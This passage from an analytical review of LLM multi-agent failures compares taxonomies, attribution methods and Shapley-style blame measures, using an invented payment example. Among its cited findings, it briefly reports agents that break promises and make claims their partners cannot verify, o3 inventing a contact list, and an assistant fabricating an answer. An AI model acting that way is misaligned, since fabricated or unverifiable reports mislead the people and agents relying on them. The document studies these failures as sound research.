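The three groups account for 44%, 32% and 24% of the labels. An earlier version, based on just over 200 traces, gave 42%, 37% and 21%, and called the system-design group "specification issues". *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes the earlier figures. The percentages in *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) are probably MAST's figures and not new evidence. The paper presents them as rates in its own runs, but they match MAST's to the decimal for many failure types.

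### How many are interaction failures?

An agent can commit six of the failure types by itself, and these make up about 46% of the labels. Four types need a second party and make up about 12%. The remaining four make up about 42% and can happen either way. For instance, an agent may repeat a step because it forgot doing it or because another agent keeps asking for it.

The group called inter-agent misalignment therefore contains many failures that have little to do with other agents. Nearly two-thirds of them occur when an agent drifts off the task or acts against its own reasoning. In one of Cemri and colleagues' examples, a maths problem asked how much John had spent at a market. The assistant correctly worked out $4,500, but then, without being led astray by another agent, it calculated what he had left and answered $5,500.

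One party may be at fault even when a failure requires two. In an AppWorld run, the agent for the music service Spotify asked its supervisor for an access token. The supervisor looked up the account passwords instead, and the team used a password as the token. Cemri and colleagues label this a failure to ask for clarification. AppWorld's specialist agents were instructed to ask the supervisor whenever they needed clarification, so an agent that guessed probably violated its specification, but the travel-booking program may have been allowed to guess.

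The clearest interaction failure among the published examples is in the system-design group. An AG2 assistant received a problem about a woman making bows from ribbon, which didn't state how much ribbon she had. It correctly replied that the problem could not be solved as stated. Its partner, a simple program, answered with a fixed message telling it to continue, so the assistant explained the difficulty again and got the same reply. Both followed their instructions, but the team could not deliver the correct answer that the assistant had already given. In a later test, Cemri and colleagues told the assistant to enter "None" in the answer box when data were missing, which gives it a recognised way to finish.

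The 32% labelled inter-agent misalignment does not measure the share of failures without a faulty agent, because it includes faults that one agent commits alone and leaves out some loops in which neither agent is faulty. The labels describe what happened in a trace, not what each agent was supposed to do.

Some labels also describe behaviour that did not make the run fail. Cemri and colleagues found incorrect checking in both successful and failed runs. They call withholding information and failing to recognise when to stop more "fatal", because these appeared almost only in failed runs. But the reported percentages are consistent with a sample of only about 30 runs per framework. If so, withholding occurred in just one failed run per framework.

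### The same model in two arrangements

Better evidence of the role of interaction comes from runs where Cemri and colleagues kept the model and the programming tasks the same but changed the framework. They ran Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder and the smaller, weaker CodeLlama 100 times each in ChatDev and in MetaGPT. The table gives the number of runs with each type of failure:

| Type of failure | Qwen in ChatDev | Qwen in MetaGPT | CodeLlama in ChatDev | CodeLlama in MetaGPT |
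|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't recognise when to stop | 94 | 3 | 97 | 76 |
| Repeats completed steps | 96 | 35 | 97 | 99 |
| Stops too early | 1 | 47 | 25 | 26 |
| Checks nothing or too little | 16 | 51 | 67 | 55 |
| Restarts the conversation | 2 | 0 | 50 | 9 |

Qwen almost always failed to recognise when to stop in ChatDev, but almost never did in MetaGPT. This nearly meets the third part of the test for an interaction failure, but the agents were not quite the same, because each framework gives the model its own roles and prompts. Qwen also stopped too early and checked too little far more often in MetaGPT than in ChatDev.

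The number of failures also varied by model. Across both frameworks, CodeLlama averaged about 6.9 failure labels per run and Qwen about 2.5. CodeLlama often restarted the conversation, especially in ChatDev, while Qwen hardly ever did.

### What the tests of remedies achieved

Cemri and colleagues tried two changes to ChatDev on 32 small programming tasks, such as writing a chess game. Before the changes, it completed 25.0% of them. In some runs, the agent playing the chief product officer had ended discussions before the team had dealt with all the requirements. The researchers rewrote the role descriptions so that only the senior agent could end a discussion and the tester had to look for unusual cases, and the success rate rose to 34.4%.

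The other change raised it to 40.6%. The main text describes it as an added check against the task's overall objective. The appendix describes a new structure in which the team keeps revising until the chief technology officer confirms that the work satisfies all the reviews or the team reaches the maximum number of rounds.

With 32 tasks, these gains amount to three and five more successes, which could be luck. On a larger benchmark of short programming problems, the changes raised the success rate from 89.6% to only 90.3% and 91.5%.

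They also tested AG2 on 200 maths problems, running each set-up six times. A clearer prompt with a verification step raised GPT-4's accuracy from about 85% to 90%. A new team with a solver, a programmer and a verifier did not significantly improve GPT-4's accuracy, but it helped GPT-4o about as much as the new prompt did.

From these results, Cemri and colleagues conjecture that better base models will not be enough, since human organisations can fail badly even when their members are highly capable. The tests support only part of this conjecture. If a team improves when its arrangement changes but its model doesn't, the old arrangement was limiting its performance. A stronger model might still have coped with that arrangement. MAST can't show how much the model and the arrangement each contribute to failures, because its developers deliberately concentrated on failures that better system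 design could reduce.

### Do newer models still have trouble working together?

The models in MAST's data, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are old by now. In *CooperBench*, Khatua, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three other models on 652 programming tasks. Two agents each had to add a different feature to the same software. They worked on separate copies and could message each other at any time. The researchers then merged the agents' changes and ran the tests for both features. People had written a joint solution for every set of features, so the assignments were compatible.

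Pairs of GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents succeeded on 25% of the tasks, about half the rate of a single agent that built both features. The gap was largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Messages between the agents reduced conflicting edits but did not raise the success rate.

This measures how much working together hurts performance more directly than MAST's labels do, because it compares a team with a single agent on the same work. But the comparison doesn't show that both agents in a failed pair were free of faults. Khatua and colleagues found agents that ignored direct questions, made claims about their code that their partners couldn't verify, and broke explicit promises. Many of these would be component faults under any sensible specification. The 25% figure may also be out of date, since Anthropic's later models shared code far more successfully.

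*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) made a similar comparison with 11 models from seven providers, using only tasks that an agent could solve alone. It argues that a simple fix can repair failures to ask a partner questions or to combine what each agent knows, but not a lack of ability. This is useful for distinguishing interaction failures from weak agents, though a prompt that helps may also be compensating for a weak agent.

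*Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) reports that most teams scored only about 6%, whether the tasks were easy, medium or hard. Among models with downloadable weights, larger ones did not always do better. Teams did better when one agent finished what another had started than when agents had to act at the same moment. The low scores don't measure only interaction failures, because language models also struggle with the spatial reasoning in such tasks when they work alone.

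How often agents ignore each other also depends on how much they communicate. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to more than 1,600 failed runs by agents that could consult a stronger model. Agents that didn't control when they consulted it often ignored its advice on programming tasks, but did so much less on another benchmark. Several of MAST's inter-agent failures can't occur without messages between agents, so a system can have fewer of them just because its agents rarely communicate.

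### Debates that end with the wrong answer

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied teams of agents that discuss a question and try to agree. They ran 7,300 tasks, mostly with three, five or seven agents, in subjects such as medicine, finance and programming. In a typical debate, the agents answered separately in the first round, then saw one another's answers and revised their own for up to four more rounds.

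The team was wrong on 3,543 tasks, and the researchers built their taxonomy from the 3,211 of those debates that lasted more than one round. They found a failure to recover from an error in 94.9% of these debates and a failure in reaching agreement in 83.4%. Errors peaked in round 2, when the agents first saw each other's answers. As a check, three people each described what had gone wrong in 200 of the debates before seeing the taxonomy, and 93.4% of the errors they described fitted one of its detailed labels.

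A debate that ends with a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover, so the 94.9% figure is less informative than the comparison with 500 successful debates. At least one error occurred in 91.2% of the successful debates, and reasoning errors were as common in them as in failed debates, at 35%. A wrong framing of the question persisted in 8% of successful debates and 60% of failed ones. Part of this difference may come from the labelling, because the annotator's instructions for the failed debates presupposed that something had gone wrong.

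Pitre and colleagues also tracked how the majority's answer changed, which gives a rough measure of the harm done by discussion. On the six subjects without programming, debates went as follows:

| Initial majority | Final answer | Share of debates |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 35.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.6% |
| Wrong | Right | 20.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40.6% |

The initial majority was right in 39% of debates and the final answer was right in 56%, so debate helped more often than it hurt. Only about 8% of the wrong final answers replaced a correct initial majority answer. But on ethics questions, accuracy fell from 70.5% to 61.5%. A group can also fail to use what one agent knows. In 13.5% of debates, a minority was right at first but did not change the group's answer.

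Letting agents retrieve evidence helped most, cutting the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4% on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. Neither increasing the team from three to seven agents nor adding a supervisor significantly changed the failure rate, although groups with a supervisor switched back and forth between answers less often. The agents ran on open-weight models, several of them small, so stronger models might handle disagreement differently.

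### Do agents misjudge what their partners know?

Cemri and colleagues suggest that many inter-agent failures come from a breakdown in *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others know, believe and intend. Ishfaq and Melo (2026), in *ToMAS*, looked for such cases in MAST's data. They kept a trace only if one agent acted without properly considering what a partner knew or intended, and the trace made clear what that agent should have done instead. Two annotators sorted 18 sample traces and agreed on all but one.

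Of 242 traces labelled as inter-agent misalignment, only 39 (16%) contained a clear case. In one, a programming agent wrote a time as hours and minutes in a field that accepts only the hour, and the testing agent didn't notice the misunderstanding before testing the schedule. The share ranged from 28 of 53 MetaGPT traces with GPT-4o to none of 86 with CodeLlama. Since unclear cases didn't count, 16% is probably an underestimate.

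Ishfaq and Melo left out another 258 AG2 traces with the same label because the agent's partner was a program that only ran code and had no beliefs to misjudge. The problem in those traces was in the protocol between the agent and the program. Some of them, like the ribbon problem, may be interaction failures in the strict sense, but Ishfaq and Melo did not examine whether either side was faulty. They classed all 13 ChatDev traces they examined as ambiguous, often because a framework setting called for a graphical interface that the task may not have required.

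They also used the 39 cases to train a small language model, but the training barely changed it. The model passed the same two of 28 test questions before and after, so it's unclear from this experiment whether such training could help.

### What nobody has counted

None of these studies counts the failed runs in which every agent met its specification. Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) come closest in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*. They classified 1,196 failures that developers reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, and recorded whether the main responsibility lay with the agent, with outside conditions, or with the interaction between the two. The last category is broader than interaction failure because it can include failures between an agent and a faulty tool. By their mapping, 63% of the failures belong to types that MAST doesn't have, many of them involving tools and infrastructure. They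 warn that their counts reflect what people report, not how common each failure is.

Counting interaction failures would also require clearer specifications than many teams have. ChatDev's original prompt listed what the testing agent "can" do, such as designing and running tests, but didn't say how thorough it had to be. A tester that ran one superficial test arguably complied. The revised prompt required it to check unusual cases and not miss any, so the same behaviour would count as a fault.

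Interaction failures could account for anywhere from none to about 54% of the labels in MAST's data. The share would be about 54% if no agent was at fault in any of the failures that need or may involve a second party, and zero if an agent was at fault in all of them. These studies can't give even a range for teams in everyday use, because they rely on benchmark tasks or on failures that somebody chose to report.

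## Why can't naming one agent and one step describe these failures?

*Failure attribution* is the task of identifying what in a failed run caused the failure. Its standard methods output the name of an agent and the number of a step, and have no label for runs in which no agent was at fault. Researchers would need such a label to count the failed runs in which every agent met its specification.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced this format and the Who&When dataset. Three annotators labelled 184 failures from 127 systems and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

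Automatic methods have since become better at reproducing the labels. The best method in the original paper found the labelled step in 14.2% of runs. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, reached 50.0% on teams assembled by software and 32.8% on a hand-built team. But better accuracy doesn't help when the labels can't describe the failure.

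### The earliest decisive error

In Who&When, an agent's action is a *decisive error* if it was a mistake and correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. Zhang and colleagues write this as

Δ(i, t) = 1 if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(i, t)) = 0, and Δ(i, t) = 0 otherwise

C(τ) = {(i, t) : Δ(i, t) = 1}

τ is the trace of the failed run, i is an agent, and t is the step at which it made a mistake. Z is the result of a run, with 1 for failure and 0 for success. The corrected trace, τ(i, t), matches τ before step t, replaces the mistake at step t with a correct action, and adjusts later actions to fit. Δ(i, t) is therefore 1 when the correction turns the failure into a success, and C(τ) is the set of all decisive errors. If there are several, the answer is the one with the smallest t.

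Naming one agent and one step works well for many component faults. For example, one assistant worked out what John had spent at the market but then answered a different question. Correcting that one mistake would have fixed the failure.

The formula doesn't define a mistake, so annotators have to decide what counts as one first. They also have to imagine the corrected trace. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) points out that annotators have no perfect replacement action and can't rerun the system from the corrected step.

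### A payment in the wrong unit

The definition doesn't fit the failure in this invented example. Agent A reads invoices and sends the amount due to agent B, which pays it. For an invoice of $50, A sends 5000, meaning cents. B reads the number as dollars and pays $5,000. Neither agent's specification includes a unit.

Changing either agent alone repairs the system, but changing both breaks it again:

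| Agents changed | A sends | B reads the number as | Payment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5000 | dollars | $5,000 | Wrong |
| Only A | 50 | dollars | $50 | Right |
| Only B | 5000 | cents | $50 | Right |
| Both | 50 | cents | $0.50 | Wrong |

This is an interaction failure in the strict sense. The system missed its goal even though both agents met their specifications, and the same two agents would have paid the right amount if the message had included a field for the unit and B had used it. Either of two different changes would have prevented the failure on its own, so the failure isn't diffuse, but it is difficult to attribute to one agent and one step.

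Under Who&When's definition, the answer depends on whether the two actions count as mistakes. If neither does, C(τ) is empty and there is no answer. If both do, C(τ) contains A's message and B's payment, and the answer is A because it acted first. A had to act first because an invoice must be read before B can pay it, so the order doesn't show which unit was right.

It is also hard to justify calling both actions mistakes. If amounts should be in dollars, only A was wrong, and if they should be in cents, only B was. Both would be wrong if every amount had to include a unit, since A left it out and B didn't ask for it, but neither specification contains that rule.

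Changing the tie-break rule can change which agent is named. When several steps qualify, *DeFA* (2026) compares how directly each one explains the failure. That rule would probably name B, whose payment was the visible error.

Zhang and colleagues asked their annotators to name a single erroneous agent in each run. In one of their prompts, they also tell language models to "decide one single agent in your mind" if no agent made an obvious mistake. A method that answered that no agent was at fault would therefore be scored wrong on every run in the dataset.

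### Labels that other researchers dispute

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, reviewed 29 of the Who&When runs and considered the labels uncertain in 14. In nine of these, the agents had made several attempts at the task, and each attempt could have its own decisive error. In five, the problem lay in coordination between agents. In seven, the reviewers found no clear error at the labelled step. (Some runs had more than one of these problems.)

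In one run, the coordinating agent told a web-browsing agent to click a control that didn't exist. The browsing agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. Both agents made mistakes, so this is not an interaction failure in the strict sense, but naming only one of them would still be misleading.

GPT-5 found the labelled step in 53% of the 15 clear runs and 7% of the 14 uncertain ones. The samples are small. The reviewers had also been comparing models' answers with the labels, and this may have influenced which labels they doubted. Even so, a dataset with this many disputed labels is a poor test of whether a method finds the real cause.

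### The moment when failure becomes inevitable

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark built from 220 failed runs of three systems. Who&When records mainly what the agents wrote, while TraceElephant also records what each agent received and how it was configured. This extra information raised one attribution method's accuracy in finding the right step from 17% to 30%.

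Fuller records help, but they would not settle which agent and step to blame in the payment example. The complete record would show that A sent 5000, B received 5000, and neither specification mentions a unit.

TraceElephant also defines the decisive step differently, as the earliest step after which every feasible continuation of the run ends in failure. The agent that acts at that step is responsible. After A sends 5000, B could still read the number as cents and pay the right amount. Failure becomes inevitable only when B pays $5,000, assuming that nobody can reverse the payment, so B is responsible. Under Who&When's definition, A is responsible for the same failure if both actions count as mistakes.

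The answer also depends on which continuations are feasible, even when B does exactly the same thing in both runs. If B is a language model that sometimes guesses cents, the run can still succeed after A's message, so B is responsible. If B is a fixed program that always reads dollars, the run can no longer succeed after A's message, so A is responsible.

If A is also a fixed program that always sends cents, the run was bound to fail before A acted. Taken literally, the formula then identifies the agent that took the first step, which could be a third agent that only forwarded the invoice to A.

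### Checks that nobody had to make

Chen and colleagues add the rule that if a later agent is explicitly responsible for checking and correcting an earlier mistake, the run remains recoverable until that agent misses it. In their example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to notice it two steps later, so the verifier's step is the decisive one.

This is reasonable when an agent has been assigned the check. Suppose the payment system has a third agent, C, whose specification requires it to compare every payment with the invoice before releasing the money. If C releases $5,000 for a $50 invoice, it has violated its specification, and the rule correctly identifies C.

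The rule doesn't apply when no agent had the job of catching the error. In the drug company's leaflet system, no agent had the job of checking the dose against the latest notice, so no verifier missed the outdated dose. The general definition then probably points to the publisher, whose action put the old dose online. But the publisher's instructions said that an approved draft was ready to go out.

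The failure was the missing check, which has no agent or step number. The two purchasing agents that each wait for the other's signed contract are an even harder case, because their trace may contain no action to name as the failure.

### Accepting several answers

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that every failure has one correct answer. For its benchmark, MP-Bench, three experts separately reviewed 289 runs. They marked each step that they thought had led to the failure, gave a reason, and described what the agent should have done instead. The answer for a run is a set of steps, each paired with a reason for choosing it. MP-Bench ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, so the ranking measures agreement, not shares of blame.

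All three experts agreed on only 16.2% of the marked steps, and 56.1% had a mark from just one expert. In and colleagues attribute this to different but reasonable views of how the agents should have approached the task, such as whether to search the web or write code first. Some of the disagreement may have a simpler cause, such as one expert marking minor slips that another ignored.

MP-Bench is an improvement for the payment example because one expert could mark A's message, another could mark B's payment, and both answers would count. The experts' reasons might mention the missing unit, which would lead an attentive developer to the actual problem.

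But every reason has to be attached to a step. An expert who thinks the message format caused the failure must still mark A's step or B's step, or mark nothing. The ranking also doesn't show whether the system needs both of two corrections or only one of them. In and colleagues advise developers to give the highest priority to steps that every expert marked. If all three experts marked both steps in the payment example and a developer changed both agents, the system would pay the supplier 50 cents.

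Other methods also return more than one step. Yeh and colleagues look for every step that contributed to the failure, even if correcting that step alone would not have made the run succeed. They still count only erroneous steps, such as one that contains an invented fact or misuses a tool. *ASCon* (2026) allows for several faulty agents, each with its own list of faulty steps. If neither A nor B made an error, both approaches should return an empty list, which is accurate but doesn't explain why the payment was wrong.

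Liao and colleagues' method searches for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. Without this search, its step accuracy on the automatically assembled teams fell from 50.0% to 33.3%. But when the method finds a loop, it reduces it to the earliest step that started or sustained the repetition and names the agent that took it. In the ribbon problem, that would mean choosing between an assistant that correctly said the problem had no answer and a program that sent its fixed reply.

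### Choosing the correction that helps most

Who&When's definition also fails when a run contains several mistakes and correcting any one of them isn't enough to rescue it. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extends the definition to these runs by defining the decisive error as the action whose correction would reduce the failure most. It keeps the original criterion for runs that one correction would rescue.

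One example is a puzzle in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. A web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions, the coordinating agent passed them on without checking, and an assistant then made up an answer. Correcting either of the first two actions would have helped, but not enough. Correcting the assistant's action would have helped most, so DCFA picks the assistant. That choice is sensible where the agents did make errors, and Who&When's definition might have given no answer.

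The extension doesn't change the result in the payment example, because one correction is enough. The definition still identifies the earliest qualifying action, which is A's if both actions count as mistakes.

The way DCFA estimates the effect of a correction adds another problem. It starts with the original trace and corrects the actions in order, keeping each correction in place while it adds the next. An action's score is the change in the result at the moment of its own correction:

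ΔS(step n) = S(steps 1 to n corrected) − S(steps 1 to n − 1 corrected)

S measures how close the predicted result is to the right answer. DCFA calculates S by comparing the two texts, but this example uses 1 for a correct payment and 0 for a wrong one to make the effect easier to see. Changing A raises S from 0 to 1, so A scores 1. Changing B as well lowers S from 1 to 0, so B scores −1. If B were changed first, B would score 1 and A would score −1.

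DCFA gets the corrected actions from a language model, which might leave B as it is because A now sends dollars. In that case B scores 0 instead of −1, and A still gets all the credit for a repair that B could have made equally well.

DCFA also returns a single action by a single agent. It can find which action in a trace is most useful to correct, but it can't return "the message had no unit", because that isn't an action.

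### A place to repair is not a fault

A developer might reply that this matters little, because naming A is useful as long as changing A repairs the system, which it does. Chen and colleagues describe attribution as a task for developers who want to repair a system, and Wang and colleagues call the decisive error the "most actionable point" for doing so.

Ma and colleagues provide the best evidence for this defence. Their method proposes a suspect step in each attempt, edits the plan or instruction there, and runs the system again from that point. This rescued 18% of the attempts on the Who&When tasks, 28% on an easier set of tasks and 49% on maths problems. Some of them might have succeeded on a second try without any edit. But two other methods, which criticised the final answer and asked for a better one, rescued none of the 26 failed Who&When runs used for comparison, so knowing roughly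 where to intervene evidently helps.

However, identifying the agent and step at fault doesn't guarantee that correcting that step will fix the failure. On the Who&When tasks, about 60% of Ma and colleagues' tests were inconclusive, often because the agents didn't carry out the edited instruction. Chen and colleagues followed their corrected runs for only three steps. They had found that many failures come from "systemic design issues", so correcting one step might not rescue the task.

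The more basic problem is that a place to repair is different from a fault. You find a fault by comparing what an agent did with its specification. A place to repair is anywhere a change would make the system work, and you find it by making the change and rerunning the system. In the payment example, A and B are both places to repair, but neither is at fault.

Which agent to change depends on facts unrelated to how either one behaved. If four other agents already send B amounts in dollars, it is easier to change A. If A also supplies an accounting program that expects cents, it is easier to change B. If B belongs to a bank that won't alter it, only A can be changed.

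Even when one agent is at fault, a change elsewhere in the system may prevent the failure. In the AI Village, o3 was at fault for inventing a contact list, but a label showing where the empty mailing-list file came from might have stopped the other agents from believing the list existed. Similarly, Ma and colleagues' repairs edit only the coordinating agent's plans and instructions, even when another agent is the suspect, so a successful edit may only work around that agent's weakness.

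*From Anomalies to Failures* (2026) describes this kind of result more accurately. It gives each error a "repair value", an estimate of whether correcting it alone would prevent or greatly reduce the failure. The value is lower if the error is one of several parallel contributors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* likewise separates the step where a run first went off course from the step whose correction would have saved it, because the two "answer different questions".

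The distinction matters when people use the labels for more than a quick repair. A company that blames A might replace it with a better model, which could just as easily send cents. A court or an insurer might hold A's owner responsible because A acted first.

Adding up labels over many runs can also mislead. Zhang and colleagues found that their methods were poor at finding the right step but usually identified the agents that the annotators blamed most often. Such totals are useful if the errors in individual runs are random and cancel out, but errors from a tie-break rule aren't random. If the earliest action always wins, the sender gets the blame in every mismatch like the one between A and B, and collecting more runs only makes the sender look worse.

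## Can blame be divided among the agents by numbers?

If it is wrong to blame one agent for the $5,000 payment, an alternative is to give each agent a share. Epidemiologists have long dealt with the same problem, because most diseases have several causes and health authorities want to know how much each one matters.

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a *sufficient cause* as a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce a disease. Each condition in the set is a component cause. If you remove one, that set no longer produces the disease, although another set might. Their invented figures for head and neck cancer show what happens when two causes often act together:

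| Cases per 100,000 people per year | Non-drinkers | Drinkers |
|---|---|---|
| **Non-smokers** | 1 | 3 |
| **Smokers** | 4 | 12 |

If the people who both smoke and drink had never smoked, their rate would be 3 instead of 12, so smoking accounts for 9 of every 12 cases, or 75%. If they had never drunk, their rate would be 4, so drinking accounts for 8 of every 12 cases, or 67%. The two shares add up to 142%. On the simplest reading of the table, 6 of the 12 cases need both causes, so both shares include them.

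The agents' shares of the blame can add up to more than 100%, with no upper limit. *The causal pie model* uses the example of a lamp that needs a bulb, wiring, a switch, a power grid and a power source. Each is 100% responsible for the light, so the total is 500%.

These shares measure what would happen if you removed one cause, not how much of the result belongs to it. The geneticist Lewontin (2006), in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*, an essay first published in 1974, argued that no such amount exists for a single event whose causes interact. If two men lay bricks, you can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. But if one man only prepares mortar for the other, comparing the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks would be an absurd way to measure them. The payment is like the second case, because A's number and B's reading of it made it wrong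 only in combination.

### How many votes would have to change

Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines a participant's *degree of responsibility* by how close the outcome came to depending on that participant's action. The degree is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on the action, or 0 if the action was not a cause.

If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, any of the six could have reversed the result by switching sides, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before one more vote could reverse the result, so k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. These degrees are not shares, which would add up to 1, because they total 6 in the first election and 11/6 in the second. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) also says that they do not behave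 like probabilities.

A high degree of responsibility means that the outcome depended on one participant. Chockler and Halpern suggest using this measure to check whether a system can survive the loss of a part. It does not measure fault, because voting for the winner breaks no rule and the definition deliberately leaves out intentions.

They define blame separately, as the degree of responsibility a participant could expect to have, given what it knew beforehand. In their example, ten marksmen shoot at a prisoner, but only one rifle has a live bullet. The marksman with that rifle has a responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thought all ten rifles were equally likely to hold the live bullet, each has a blame of 1/10. Neither responsibility nor blame depends on a specification.

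The definition also assumes that causes never run in a circle. To apply it to the two booksellers, you would have to treat each day's price as a separate event. Every price in the spiral would then have a degree of 1 for the final price of $23.7 million, because a sensible price on any one day would have lowered all the later ones.

In the payment example, A and B each have a degree of 1, because changing either would have made the payment correct. That is accurate, but two real mistakes that do harm only together would also get a degree of 1 each. The next measure distinguishes the two cases.

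### Averaging over every order

The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides credit for a result among players so that the individual credits add up to the whole. The players join one at a time, and each gets credit for how much the result changes when it joins. That change depends on who has already joined, so each player's credit is averaged over every possible order.

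The same averaging works for causes of cancer. Removing smoking first lowers the rate by 9, and then removing drinking lowers it by 2. In the other order, removing drinking lowers it by 8 and removing smoking by 3. Averaging the two orders assigns 6 cases to smoking and 5 to drinking, which add up to the 11 cases above the background rate. Each cause's share is the cases it produces without the other, plus half of the 6 that need both.

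In *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (2020), Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell apply this averaging to ten risk factors for stroke. Ten factors can be ordered in about 3.6 million ways, so they use a random sample of orders and suggest sampling at least 1,000.

In symbols, the Shapley value of player i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here n is the number of players, v(S) is the result when only the group S has joined, and the sum covers every group S that doesn't include i. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

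Measuring each agent's contribution by removing one agent at a time can miss the contributions of agents that duplicate each other's work. In an example from *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), three agents each give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Removing any one of them leaves the team's score unchanged, so each appears to contribute 0. The Shapley value, which averages what an agent adds over every order in which the agents could join the team, gives each a third of the 14 points.

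The Shapley value also divides blame sensibly when a failure needs two bad steps, a case Shah (2026) considers in *Causal Agent Replay*. If you redo one step and keep the other bad, each step looks fully responsible, and their effects add up to about 2. If the other step also runs afresh, each looks irrelevant, and the effects add up to about 0. The Shapley value gives each step half the blame. Shah tested this on an artificial system with a known answer, and the method gave the two bad steps 0.44 and 0.45 and a third, harmless step about 0.

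### Two scores of zero

For the payment in the wrong unit, let the players be the change to A and the change to B. The system scores 1 if it pays the right amount and 0 if it doesn't, so the score is 1 when exactly one agent changes and 0 otherwise.

As in DCFA's scoring, A gets 1 if its change comes first and −1 if B's does, but the Shapley value averages the two orders:

φ(A) = ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0

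B's score is also 0, by the same calculation. Anyone who saw only these scores would conclude that neither agent mattered, since a third agent that only filed the receipt would also score 0. The two scores had to add up to 0 because changing both agents leaves the system as broken as changing neither.

The missing information is in the *interaction index*, which measures how much one change alters the effect of another:

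I(A, B) = v({A, B}) − v({A}) − v({B}) + v(∅) = 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2

Changing B is worth +1 if A stays as it was and −1 if A has changed, which is a difference of −2. So the whole effect lies in the pair. The table compares this with two real mistakes that do harm only together:

| | Payment in the wrong unit | Two joint mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Result of changing one agent | 1 | 1 |
| Result of changing both | 0 | 1 |
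| Each agent's degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 |
| Each agent's Shapley value | 0 | ½ |
| Interaction index | −2 | −1 |

With more agents, the index averages the same difference over all groups of the other agents. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains that the natural requirements that single out the Shapley value for individuals allow many different scores for pairs. The paper also criticizes the usual index because adding it to the individual scores doesn't give the total. Here the sum is −2 and the total is 0.

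The paper's own index assigns the scores that best reproduce the result for every group. In the payment example, it gives 1 to each agent and −2 to the pair, and these scores add up to the correct result for all four combinations. The other method also gives the pair −2, but it gives each agent alone 0.

Epidemiologists can also assign a share of cases to a combination of causes. The method in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* assigns weights to classes of sufficient causes, and the weights add up to exactly 100%. In the cancer table, it would attribute half the cases to the class that requires both smoking and drinking.

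A score for the pair warns a developer not to make both repairs. It still doesn't reveal that the message lacked a unit.

### Do a few agents drive extreme events?

In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) gave a Shapley value to every action in three kinds of simulation with language-model agents. In an economy, 10 agents decided whether to work and how much to spend. In a market, 10 agents traded 10 share indices. On a social network, 20 agents posted and reacted to each other's posts. An event counted as extreme when the volatility of inflation or share prices, or the spread of opinions, passed a limit chosen by experts.

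To test what an action contributed, the researchers replaced it with a "safe" one. In the economy this meant working and spending at a fixed rate of 80%, in the market it meant holding, and on the social network it meant doing nothing. They then re-ran the simulation, replaying the actions they had kept. An economy run had about 338 actions, far too many to test every combination, so they sampled 1,000 random orders of the actions, which takes about 338,000 re-runs for each original run. In small simulations with 20 actions, the sampled scores closely matched the exact ones.

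Tang and colleagues conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events. They measure concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all agents have equal scores and 0.9 if one agent out of ten has the entire score. The averages ranged from 0.33 to 0.61. The coefficient would be 0.5 if five of ten agents shared the risk equally and the other five had none, so "small subset" somewhat overstates the concentration.

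Chance alone also produces some concentration. If each agent's score were drawn at random from a bell curve centred on zero, the coefficient would be about 0.37 for 10 agents and 0.39 for 20. The social network's values, 0.33 to 0.40, are no higher than that, but the economy's and the market's are higher.

A further test gives better evidence that some actions matter much more than others. In the economy with GPT-4o mini, replacing the ten highest-scoring actions reduced the risk by 45%, compared with 8% for ten random actions. In the market, the reductions were 60% and 1%. The replacements were the same safe actions used to calculate the scores, which favours the method, but the differences are large.

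Assigning each agent a share of the blame would be evidence against failures without a faulty agent only if a high score meant that the agent was faulty. In one market example, the agent with the highest risk was following its prompt, which told it to invest for the short term, while a low-risk agent had a long-term strategy.

The method must divide the whole risk among the actions, so it cannot assign any of it to the market's rules or to the way agents react to each other. The scores also depend on which actions are chosen as safe. If the safe action is to hold, an agent that never trades always scores exactly 0, and an agent that trades often has more chances to get a high score.

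The payment example shows how much can depend on that choice. Neither specification contained a rule about units, so the expert supplies one. An expert who thinks amounts should be in dollars would replace A's message and leave B's action alone, so A would get the whole score. An expert who prefers cents would give B the whole score.

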